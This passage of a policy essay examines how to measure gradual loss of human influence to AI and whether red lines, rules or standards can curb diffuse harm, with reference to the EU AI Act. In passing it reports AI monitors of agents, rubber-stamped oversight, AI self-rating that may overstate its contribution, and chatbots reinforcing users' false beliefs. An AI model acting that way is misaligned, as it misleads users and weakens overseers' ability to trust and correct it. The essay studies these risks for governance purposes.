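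She also needs something like the harbour scale. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained outsiders can check a physical measurement like this against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. If a law limited AI-made decisions, a company could pay someone to click "approve" and report every decision as human-made.

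### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, but few of these indicators have data good enough to base a law on.

| Proposed indicator | Data now | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | Official statistics | It changes for many reasons besides AI |
| AI's share of national income, separate from labour and capital | Apparently no standard series | Accounts credit AI's earnings to the firms that own or use it |
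| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | Studies of particular products | Nobody has settled what counts as "major" |
| Spending by AI without supervision | Apparently no public series | Payment records don't show whether a person approved |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | Estimates from detection software | Detectors make mistakes, and people and AI often work together |
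| Relationships between people and AI | Surveys and company data | AI companies hold the best records |
| Complexity of legislation | The laws are public | Long laws can be clear and short ones obscure |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Scattered disclosures | Governments keep much of this secret |
| Effectiveness of voting and other democratic mechanisms | Expert ratings | Experts disagree, and ratings may change late |

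Unsupervised spending looks like the most promising indicator for a law to use. Payments can be totaled, and banks keep records independently of the companies that spend the money, though someone would still have to label the payments that AI agents start. The complexity of legislation looks like a much weaker indicator, because it would improve if a ministry used AI to write shorter, clearer laws, even as AI took over more of the drafting.

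The indicator for corporate decisions depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Anthropic found that in a typical session with its coding tool, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Counting every decision might therefore make Claude appear to be in charge, but counting only decisions about what to build would not.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact among the things struggling to keep up with the technology.

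### Wages and young workers

Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for so long that a large fall would be easy to notice but hard to interpret. Suppose a country's output grows from 100 to 150 while total pay grows from 60 to 63. Labour's share falls to 42%, although workers earn slightly more. This would fit the account of people growing richer while losing influence, but a rise in monopoly profits could produce the same numbers. The share can also hide a shift in pay from thousands of cashiers to a few AI engineers, because both groups' pay counts as labour income.

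*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks young workers in more detail, using records from the US payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning roughly how many of their tasks a language model could help to automate. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

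Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the gap descriptive and do not claim that AI caused it. When they published an earlier version in 2025, economists at Google attributed the gap to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The new version tests this and other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. The gap was about 18 percentage points, and it barely changed after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or for remote work. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved it to 9 points. With all three adjustments, one estimate was 5 points, but it was so uncertain that the true gap could be zero or as large as the original.

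It is unclear whether researchers should adjust for education. If the pandemic harmed students' learning, employers might have hired fewer graduates even without AI, and the adjustment rightly removes that effect. But AI may be best at replacing the knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment also removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

The size of the measured harm also depends on the baseline. Compared with the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. A regulator would report a fall of about 30 points if they measured from the mid-2020 peak, but only about 17 if they measured from 2018–2019.

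A national survey found a much smaller gap between 2022 and 2024, about 2 points and possibly zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, but ADP's payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

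Another drawback of using the series as a basis for law is that ADP owns the underlying records and outsiders cannot recheck them. Outsiders can still follow the updated results on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public *Canaries dashboard*.

### AI's share of AI research

Anthropic publishes an unusually direct measure of how much work people hand over to AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction,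 but none had reached AL5.

A cut-off like AL4 can exaggerate change. If a quarter of the tasks were just below it in February, a slight improvement in Claude could have moved them all above it by August. Publishing the share of work at every level each month would make this easier to judge.

The source of the data is a bigger weakness. Anthropic built the index from its own work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and its own models did the rating. If Claude overstates its contribution, every figure will be too high. If a new version of Claude rates tasks differently, the index could change even if the work has not. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that companies have no standard method. Until they share one, nobody can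 combine Anthropic's figure with a rival's. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators.

Surveying employees might not give better data. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. A law that applied only at AL5 might therefore take effect too late.

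Some of Anthropic's other figures are counts, which are easier to add up. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of the agents' billion or more decisions. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those went to human reviewers. If every developer published these counts, a regulator could see whether human review was growing along with the number of agents.

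### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a more personal loss of influence in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers treat a person as disempowered in a situation if the person believes false things, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each problem.

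| Type of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a user's belief in a plot against him | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | A user relies on Claude to decide who is a good person | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Action | A user sends a partner messages that Claude wrote | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also covers conversations with moderate potential, so it is not a subset of the column before it.

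The researchers also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence, and personal vulnerability. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

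A Claude model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a case "moderate" when a person would have rated it "severe" counts as close agreement. The researchers also consider their estimates of actual harm a lower bound, because users who regret taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

At 100 million conversations a day, even a 0.076% rate of severe potential for reality distortion amounts to 76,000 conversations daily. The number of people affected is unknown. If the risk were the same in every conversation and independent each time, someone who had 1,000 conversations would have a 53% chance of at least one severe case. If a few vulnerable users account for most cases, the risk for nearly everyone else is much lower. Rating transcripts separately also misses cumulative harm to someone like the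 lonely teenager in the earlier example, whose thousand conversations might each be rated "none" or "mild".

### Harm without an incident

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up from users more often than average. People have little reason to report a conversation they liked, which is partly why incident databases undercount diffuse harm.

An entry in an AI incident database normally needs an event, a system and a victim. A case in which a chatbot tells a named patient to take a dangerous dose has all three. The decline in young people's employment is harder to record because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it came from reduced hiring rather than more workers leaving. A graduate who would have found a job in 2021 doesn't know which employer would have hired her, and there is no dismissal to record. Correlated failures are hard to count. If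 100 hospitals lose the same AI tool on one day, a database might contain 100 incidents or one, depending on who files the report.

Formal risk assessment has a similar blind spot. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* explains that the methods developed for reactors and aircraft assume engineers can identify most failures in advance. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for assessments of systemic risk but leave the method largely undefined. The paper itself focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control, and leaves out worker displacement.

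Excess-death estimates from public health are a better model than incident reports. After a heatwave, statisticians compare the number of deaths with the number they would normally expect, which lets them estimate the excess without knowing which deaths the heat caused. The 19% employment gap is the same kind of estimate. Its weakness is the expected figure, because there is no otherwise similar country without AI to compare with the United States.

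### Attribution, delay and helpful delegation

A measure of total harm does not show who contributed to it. ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that adopted AI were the ones that hired fewer young people. They found that the decline was steepest in the states that used Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed jobs. This is evidence that AI played a role, but those states may differ in other ways, and the comparison does not show how much of the decline any particular company caused.

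Delay makes attribution harder. If it takes ten years to train a senior engineer, a fall in junior hiring in 2026 may not cause a shortage until 2036, when some of the firms responsible may have closed. Measurement error adds more delay. Suppose the share of decisions made by people falls by one point a year, and a yearly survey measures it with a margin of error of three points. The difference between two surveys has a margin of error of about four points, so an official comparing the first survey with the latest would have to wait about five years to be confident of any decline.

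Even a perfect count of the tasks people hand over to AI would include many they are glad to give up. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between helpful assistance and harmful displacement as an open research question. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, and so loses a skill without losing any ability to act on her values. In another of their examples, a busy person asks AI to write a public comment about a plan to clear a forest. She could still have written her own, but the AI's comment misrepresents her view, so her influence supports a position she does not hold.

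Current usage statistics cannot separate such cases. Anthropic classed 52% of conversations with Claude in November 2025 as augmentation, where the user and Claude work together, and 45% as automation. Automation was more common in its previous report, and changes to the product may explain part of the reversal. Such changes can shift the percentages even when nobody's influence has changed.

It may be more useful to measure whether people can take a task back from AI. A manager who lets AI arrange her meetings can easily go back to arranging them herself tomorrow. The hospital with twenty tools would need months of hiring and retraining, and an auditor could check how much time and money this took.

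### Warning signs from ecology

Some ecosystems change suddenly after years of gradual pressure, as when a clear lake turns murky. Ecologists look for a warning sign called critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. In a simple model, a disturbance x changes from one period to the next according to

x(next) = a × x(now) + random shock

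where a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the disturbance that remains. If a is 0.5, half the disturbance disappears in one period. If a is 0.9, that takes between six and seven periods. The variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − a², so it roughly quadruples as a rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An ecologist who cannot observe a directly can therefore look for larger swings, and for readings that increasingly resemble the ones just before them.

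Kulveit and colleagues want early-warning indicators for dangerous feedback loops, and Fujimoto and Benz suggest that time-series methods might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. The ecological method needs many readings from a period in which the shocks stay about the same size. The press reports on Anthropic's index compare only two months. ADP's series has 66 monthly readings since January 2021, but they include the recovery from a pandemic, which could cause large swings unrelated to AI.

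The method also requires a tipping point. In the insurance example, people's share of decisions declines smoothly, with no approaching threshold to slow its recovery. The method would not warn of a faulty update that disables 100 healthy institutions at once.

Tracking recovery time could work better where an inspector can observe recovery directly. Suppose she attends a hospital's yearly drill, in which staff work without AI tools, and records how long they take to clear the resulting backlog. If that takes two days one year, three the next and six the year after, with similar numbers of patients and staff, the hospital is becoming less able to absorb a disturbance. The inspector could require more staff without knowing where the tipping point was.

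## Do red lines ignore diffuse risks and mark them as acceptable?

None of the Global Call's example red lines would require an inspector to measure how long a hospital takes to recover from a day without AI. A critic could argue that red lines cannot cover harm that builds up across many acts, and that people will take an omission as approval. A critic could also argue that negotiating red lines may use up time and political capital that states could have used to address cumulative harm.

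### When a prohibition can limit the total

The claim about coverage is that a limit L on each act, checked one act at a time, leaves the total without a ceiling.

This reasoning fails when L is zero. Suppose a country with n courts forbids AI from deciding criminal sentences. The permitted number of sentences decided by AI is n × 0 = 0, however many courts there are. The strong form of the claim, that no list of prohibitions could stop harm from building up, is therefore wrong, because a prohibition can do so if it covers every contributing act, however small.

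A complete ban is practical only for uses of AI that people can do without. A country can manage without AI judges, but few health ministries would ban software that types up consultations, even though a hospital's dependence on AI can begin there. Most diffuse harm comes from useful applications like this, and any limit short of a ban lets the total harm grow.

In December 2025, experts in London discussed several red lines set at zero at the Athens Roundtable, a series of conferences on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises the closed session, in which 76 people from 16 countries considered what states should never permit. The ideas it reports had notable support but not full consensus. One was that no AI should decide criminal penalties or matters such as removing a child from its parents. Another was that people should be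 able to contest any AI-driven decision that materially affects their lives. Both apply to every case, so they would preserve some human influence however many cases there were.

A proposed red line on infrastructure would also address part of the problem. Under it, AI could recommend actions to the operators of power grids, water systems and financial services but could never carry them out without a person's approval. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* likewise lists running critical infrastructure without human oversight as an unacceptable use. If ten grid operators shared a model that recommended the same wrong shutdown, a person at each one would have to approve it first. This protects against a correlated failure only if those people actually check the recommendation. In the discussion of military AI, participants warned that it will always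 be hard to verify whether a human is merely rubber-stamping a machine's decision, and the same is true of grid operators.

The proposed red line on persuasion comes closer to covering cumulative harm. It would keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs or create emotional attachment "at a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of users". A regulator applying it would add up the system's effects on all its users, so a thousand mildly harmful conversations could count toward a breach even if no single one would be a breach by itself.

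A red line that caps the harm from each AI system would still miss harm that several companies cause together. Suppose a regulator bars any chatbot that makes more than a million people emotionally dependent on it. Twelve companies could each release a chatbot that makes a different 900,000 people dependent, for a total of 10.8 million, without crossing the line. The regulator could count across companies instead, but would then have to decide which of the twelve to stop.

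Even one system's effect is difficult to measure. Participants suggested comparing what people can do alone, what they can do with AI and what AI can do by itself, but they had trouble defining "material" manipulation. The effects of manipulation vary from person to person and often appear late, so several participants feared that companies' demands for quantifiable evidence would mean nobody ever addressed the harm.

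If current lists merely omit diffuse harms, drafters can add them, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) did in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their first draft, in November 2024, defined intolerable risk only by capabilities that malicious users could exploit. After consulting other experts, they added large-scale discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. They came to think that the most probable "insidious" risk was the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields, including workplace automation with no measures to soften its effects.

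Raman and colleagues set thresholds for companies and governments to adapt rather than drawing red lines themselves. They also expect cumulative risks to require close monitoring and commitments from everyone involved in AI, so they do not treat a longer list as sufficient. The remaining claim about coverage is that red lines cannot limit the total of a useful activity spread across many actors. A workable red line that did so would disprove this claim, but none of the proposals from London would.

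### Drawing the line before it is too late

One of the campaign's organisers argues the opposite, that red lines are among the few defences against gradual change. There may be no sudden jump between current models and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), and no accident large enough to serve as a warning, so people could pass the point of no return without noticing. A line agreed in advance gives states a definite place to stop, provided they draw it before that point.

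A fixed rule is a good way to counter the drift of norms. With one, the hospital manager who kept waiving checks would have had to compare each exception with the practice everyone had originally agreed on.

Deciding where to put the line is harder. The London participants thought any threshold for AI that improves AI would be arbitrary, because the improvement is continuous and AI systems already help train other AI systems. A minimum voting age is also arbitrary, but few people gain much by arguing about whether it should be 18 or 19. A company that has to stop at an AI threshold could lose its lead to a rival, so it would have good reason to demand proof that the danger begins exactly there.

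Participants also proposed banning AI systems from updating their own weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, while running. Because this rule bans a kind of act, it needs no threshold. The rule is clear, but a company could obey it and still automate its research by using AI to design and train a separate, more capable model.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, use the term "specification problem" for this gap between a precise rule and the danger it is meant to prevent. They interviewed 25 AI researchers, including the one who called red lines dumb but trustworthy, in August and September 2025.

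Anthropic's index of AI-led research stood at 26% in August 2026. If states had forbidden AI from leading more than a quarter of a company's research, Anthropic would have been in breach. But a slightly stricter rating by Claude could have brought the company back into compliance without any change in how it did its research.

Timing is another problem. One interviewee said a line drawn too early could hold back beneficial development, while one drawn too late would be useless. Another expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. The campaign organiser partly agrees and thinks it would probably have been a mistake to ban models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

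The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far AI has taken over AI research. Five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds. These numbers are weak evidence about researchers in general, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. They also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, so some interviewees may have been thinking of a warning threshold rather than a ban.

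The organiser's argument works best where a few companies could stop. If the human share of insurance decisions fell to an agreed minimum, everyone would know the line had been crossed. But no insurer would have crossed it alone, and each could reasonably ask why it should be the one to rehire people.

### The EU's AI Act as a test case

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) combines prohibitions with broader duties, so it is a practical test of how much diffuse harm a law can cover by using both.

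The Act's prohibitions, in Article 5, cover subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, some ways of sorting people by their biometric data, and some live remote identification, such as by facial recognition. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might cover a chatbot that isolates lonely teenagers, if a regulator judged its behaviour over many conversations. It would not cover the hospital's twenty tools, because they don't exploit anyone.

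The duties to manage "systemic risk" look more promising. Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that in finance this term refers to cascading failures within a network of banks and markets. The Act extends it to AI's effects on society, which could include damage to democratic processes or worse inequality.

The Act's definition is narrower than this suggests, because the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. The capability requirement fits a new cyberweapon better than a slow loss of human influence. If ten million people come to rely on a model that was among the most advanced in 2025, the harm may be greatest in 2028. By then, better models would have made its capabilities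 ordinary, so the risk might no longer meet the definition.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* details these duties as part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the Act. It assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies will be subject to them. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chapter warns that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. It urges the Commission to reserve the duties for risks specific to the most advanced models. This would let regulators focus their efforts, but it would leave out harm from the combined use of many ordinary models.

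Under the code, every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, took four categories of systemic risk from the Act, and only the weapons category matches one in the code. The other three were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and bias and discrimination. The code partly covers the first two under cyberattack and manipulation, but a company no longer has to assess discrimination as a risk in its own right.

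Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, using a long list of examples. The table applies the bans and the code to some of the diffuse harms described so far.

| Harm | Banned by Article 5? | One of the four compulsory risks? | Example in the code that might cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shifts the beliefs of a large population | Only if it uses a banned method | Yes, if it amounts to harmful manipulation | Democratic processes |
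| Many similar tools reject the same people | Only for some uses, such as social scoring | No | Non-discrimination |
| A faulty update stops AI tools in every hospital | No | No, unless an attacker causes it | Critical sectors |
| Thousands of firms hire fewer young people | No | No | Economic security |
| People lose influence over the economy and the state | No | No, because "control" means control of a model | Concentration of power |

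How most diffuse harms are treated therefore depends on the last column, where companies must consider the examples but decide for themselves whether a risk is systemic and whether it comes from their model. Carey objects that the Act lets the companies it regulates define risk. A developer could sincerely conclude that a fall in junior hiring comes from thousands of employers' decisions and not from its model.

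The code does take some account of scale. It treats the number of users and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk, and it counts harm that compounds or is hard to reverse as more likely to be systemic. But it gives the same extra weight to harm that happens quickly or that a few actors can trigger, and a gradual loss of influence has neither feature. The Act's examples include a chain reaction that starts from "a particular event" and affects a whole city, sector or community. The faulty hospital update fits this description well, but the hospital's growing dependence doesn't, because no particular event sets it off.

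Regulation can also miss harm from products that other companies build on a model. Carey argues that the Act recognises systemic risk in models but may leave products that cause it without meaningful oversight, unless they belong to one of the Act's high-risk categories. Suppose a small firm sells an app that uses a large model to write objections to planning proposals. The model's developer assesses the model, but the app probably isn't high-risk, so nobody has to assess how planning offices would be affected if fifty thousand people used it.

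A similar gap exists between companies. Under the code, each signatory must decide whether its model's overall risk is acceptable, but nobody has to add up the risks that different companies have accepted. If ten companies each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a major accident, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 9.6%. A regulator might find 1% tolerable and 9.6% intolerable.

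The Act is stronger evidence that prohibitions can coexist with broader duties than that those duties solve the problem of diffuse risks. Its duties mention most of the diffuse harms in the table, but they apply to one company's model at a time.

### Do red lines crowd out other work?

Red lines would displace work on diffuse harm only if time and political capital were scarce, states diverted them from that work rather than from something else, and the agreement helped later work on diffuse harm too little to make up for the loss.

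There is good evidence that the European Commission's AI Office is short of staff and time. The chairs who drafted the Commission's code wrote that the office's staff constantly had to meet urgent deadlines, so it was nobody's job to follow the latest developments in AI and think about what they meant for the office. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. An office like this could easily neglect slow problems, but the chairs blamed the deadlines and the shortage of staff, not time spent on prohibitions.

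There is weaker evidence that red lines draw attention away from diffuse risks. Raman and colleagues argue that companies' safety policies concentrate on the misuse of advanced, sometimes futuristic capabilities and give too little attention to present harms and long-term effects such as the decline of democratic norms. This is a reasonable concern, and it led them to widen their own work. But they do not measure how much effort anyone moved from one problem to another, and their argument is about company policies rather than treaties.

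In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 while adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. We would expect this pattern if bans displaced broader duties. But the amendment's stated purpose was to simplify the Act, and lawmakers might have postponed the duties even if nobody had proposed new bans.

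Proponents reply that red lines prepare the way for other agreements. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* acknowledges that red lines are not a complete solution, but describes them as groundwork for common standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. The Future Society adds that incident reports could show where states need new lines.

Some of this groundwork would help with diffuse harm. If cloud companies had to log large AI workloads, as the London participants suggested, regulators could use the same records to estimate how much work AI does across the economy. Incident reports would help less, because a harm like graduates not being hired involves no specific incident to report.

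The London meeting also shows that people can work on both problems at once. Participants who had come to discuss prohibitions also recommended impact assessments for children and monitoring throughout a system's life. They broadly preferred gradual progress through existing coalitions and laws to waiting for an ambitious treaty. The gradual approach would probably use less political capital. But the seven areas in which they identified red lines did not include employment or the gradual loss of human influence.

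A convincing test would compare regulators who started working on red lines with similar regulators who did not. Suppose both groups initially spent a tenth of their staff time on problems such as job losses and dependence on AI. If that share fell to a twentieth only among the regulators working on red lines, that would be good evidence that red lines displace this work. If the share stayed the same or rose in both groups, displacement would look unlikely.

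### Does leaving something out make it seem acceptable?

Most legal systems permit whatever no rule forbids. The hospital's twenty tools would be lawful with or without a treaty, so leaving them off the treaty's list of prohibitions could do harm only by making people less worried about them. For that to happen, the hospital's managers would have to know about the list, take the omission as a judgement that the tools were safe, and become less careful as a result.

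The closest evidence is in how lawmakers designed the rules. Under the EU's code, a signatory may develop or sell a model only if the signatory finds its systemic risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a process that the company must repeat until every identified risk is acceptable. A company that never identified job losses as a risk could still declare the overall risk acceptable, and a customer might assume that someone had considered job losses.

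That false reassurance would come from the finding of acceptability, which a bare list of bans does not include. However, the organisers of the Global Call also want states to license advanced systems, and a hospital manager could more easily mistake a licence for a general endorsement than take comfort from what a treaty leaves out.

Carey argues that the EU's rules give the false impression that compliant models are safe. Paz similarly warns that documents, audits and certificates can create a false sense of control, and that companies learn to design products around legal categories. They might split a high-risk system into parts or rename it without making it any safer. Both arguments are plausible but theoretical, and neither author tested whether officials, buyers or the public had become less cautious.

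Some of the London participants expected governments and AI companies to cite national security and insist that superficial human oversight was enough to satisfy a red line. This prediction is closer to the claim, since they would be using compliance as an excuse, but it concerns conduct close to a line more than harms that no line covers.

Drafters can also state that falling below a red line does not make a risk acceptable. Raman and colleagues quote the second draft of the EU's code, which would have required a company to stop if it could not appropriately reduce a risk, even one "below an unacceptable level". A treaty could include a similar clause, though people might remember the list of red lines better than the clause.

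The evidence for this claim is the weakest of the three, because none of the works cited to support it measured anyone's beliefs. A widely publicised list of dangerous uses could instead make people more suspicious of AI in general.

An experiment could help test whether listing prohibited uses makes people treat unlisted risks as acceptable. Researchers could ask 1,500 hospital managers whether to buy another AI tool when their hospital already has nineteen. A third would see only a description of the tool, a third would also read a treaty's list of prohibited uses, and the rest would read the description, the list and a statement that omission does not mean approval. If 40% of the first group asked for a further safety review but only 30% of the second did, the list would have made managers less careful. If the third group's figure was also 40%, adding that statement to the treaty might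 be enough to prevent the problem. Equal figures in all three groups would be evidence against the effect, at least among hospital managers.

The experiment would not show what happens if states announce a red line and then fail to enforce it. Many London participants thought red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification. If a company openly crossed a line and faced no consequences, its rivals would have a much clearer reason to think the conduct was acceptable than if it had been left off the list.

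## Rules and standards in international obligations

A red line is a rule, so the states that agree on it settle in advance what it forbids. They could instead agree on a standard, a general obligation such as "reasonable care", and leave someone to decide later what it requires in a particular case. For a pharmacy, "store this vaccine below 8 °C" is a rule and "store this vaccine safely" is a standard. Because a standard doesn't rely on a list of forbidden acts, it may be better suited to harm that builds up through acts a rule would permit, depending on who applies it and what they judge.

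### Paying now or paying later

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply. Lawmakers who write a rule have to do their research first, for example by finding out at what temperature a vaccine spoils. If they write a standard, that work falls on the people who use it, such as the pharmacist buying a fridge, the lawyer she consults and the judge who hears the case after a batch goes bad.

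If a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per use, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 per use, their total costs are equal at 20 uses.

| Number of uses | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 520 |

A "use" of a law is any occasion on which someone works out what it requires, so a law that reaches court twice a year may have thousands of uses. Frequent use favours rules, so they suit common situations, such as thousands of hospitals buying similar AI tools, while standards suit rare ones, such as a country's first attempt to let AI run its power grid.

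People are also more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A pharmacist who can read "8 °C" on a vaccine label is more likely to comply than one told to store the vaccine "safely", who may have to pay for advice or may learn what the word meant only after the vaccine has spoiled.

People often complain that rules forbid too much or too little. Kaplow separated this problem from the choice between rules and standards. His later summary, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes how finely a law sorts behaviour from when it supplies that detail, before or after people act. A rule with a separate temperature limit for each of 200 vaccines would fit the facts better than a single limit, but lawmakers would have to do much more work to write it.

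Rapid change weakens the case for a rule. If lawmakers had to rewrite the rule every two years and people used it eight times a year, the rule would cost 116 in each two-year period. The standard would cost 100 in the first period and 80 in each later one, because it would not need rewriting.

Court rulings can also make a standard cheaper over time. If ten rulings settled what "safely" means, and each later use cost only 1, then 100 uses would cost 160 in total, compared with 200 for the rule. The pharmacists in the first ten cases would have to guess what the standard required, but later pharmacists would have something close to a rule.

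### Standards without a court

In disputes between states, courts may never issue those ten rulings. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and most disagreements about a treaty never reach any court, so each government interprets the standard for itself. In Kaplow's terms, a government still pays 5 for every use, but it gets only its own lawyers' answer, while a rival government pays the same for a different answer.

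If a treaty required "adequate human oversight" of military AI, one state might take this to mean that an officer must approve every strike, and another that an officer must be able to switch the system off. Each would choose the reading that suited its own forces and hold its rival to the stricter one. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, makes this complaint about "responsible AI" and adds that ideas such as responsibility, security and rights often do not translate across geopolitical divides.

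Sanctions for breaching international obligations are also weak. A national regulator can fine a company that fails to take reasonable care, but a government that shows another government has failed to do so can usually do little more than complain or stop complying itself.

General obligations have a good record of still applying when technology changes. According to an article in Just Security, most international rules are flexible enough to cover AI already. The article cites the International Court of Justice, which applied the ban on the use of force and the laws of war to all weapons, whatever their technology. The court did not need a new treaty to do this, but in the same 1996 opinion, on nuclear weapons, it could not decide the hardest case, whether using them would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake.

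### Why states may need rules more than courts do

Clear rules can make mistaken accusations of cheating between states less likely, an advantage that Kaplow's costs do not include. States often enforce agreements by reciprocity, with each complying for as long as it believes the other does, so a mistaken accusation can end the agreement. If each year brings a 20% chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and the agreement ends, it has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years. If a clear rule reduces the yearly chance of a mistake to 5%, the agreement has about a 60% chance of lasting that long. These percentages are invented, but reducing mistakes has a large effect on the survival of any agreement that has to last.

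Rules also leave less room for excuses. The hospital manager who kept waiving the second check could defend each waiver as reasonable under a standard, but under a rule that two doctors check every dose, she would be in breach the first time, however good her reasons. Opposition politicians, journalists and junior staff can also point to a broken rule without first having to show that the conduct was unreasonable.

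It is less certain that specific rules can be agreed quickly. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* argues that treaties on specific problems, such as autonomous weapons, may narrow the bargaining between countries and allow early agreement on what is feasible. But states have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, and the effort to negotiate a binding treaty had recently suffered a setback when Goldberg interviewed Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. A narrow subject gives negotiators less to discuss, but it also lets each government see exactly what it would have to give up.

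### One act or the total

Whether a law can deal with cumulative harm depends mainly on the unit of assessment, meaning the thing judged under the law. The choice between rules and standards does not settle the question.

| | Judges a single act | Judges the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | No AI system may authorise a nuclear launch | Boats may take no more than 4,000 fish a year from the lake |
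| **Standard** | A hospital must take reasonable care when it buys an AI tool | A state must take reasonable steps to keep its hospitals able to work without AI |

A standard in the left-hand column ("must take care") misses cumulative harm just as a ban on particular acts ("must not") does, because both are applied to one act at a time. A regulator who asked whether each of the hospital's twenty purchases was reasonable would find that each one was, and would miss the harm they cause together.

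A judge applying a standard has some freedom to consider more than the individual tool. She could find the twentieth tool unreasonable because the hospital already had nineteen, while an inspector applying a rule about individual tools could not. But she would be attributing to the last purchase a dependence that all twenty had created. She would also have only one hospital's records, and might never learn that every other hospital had bought from the same supplier.

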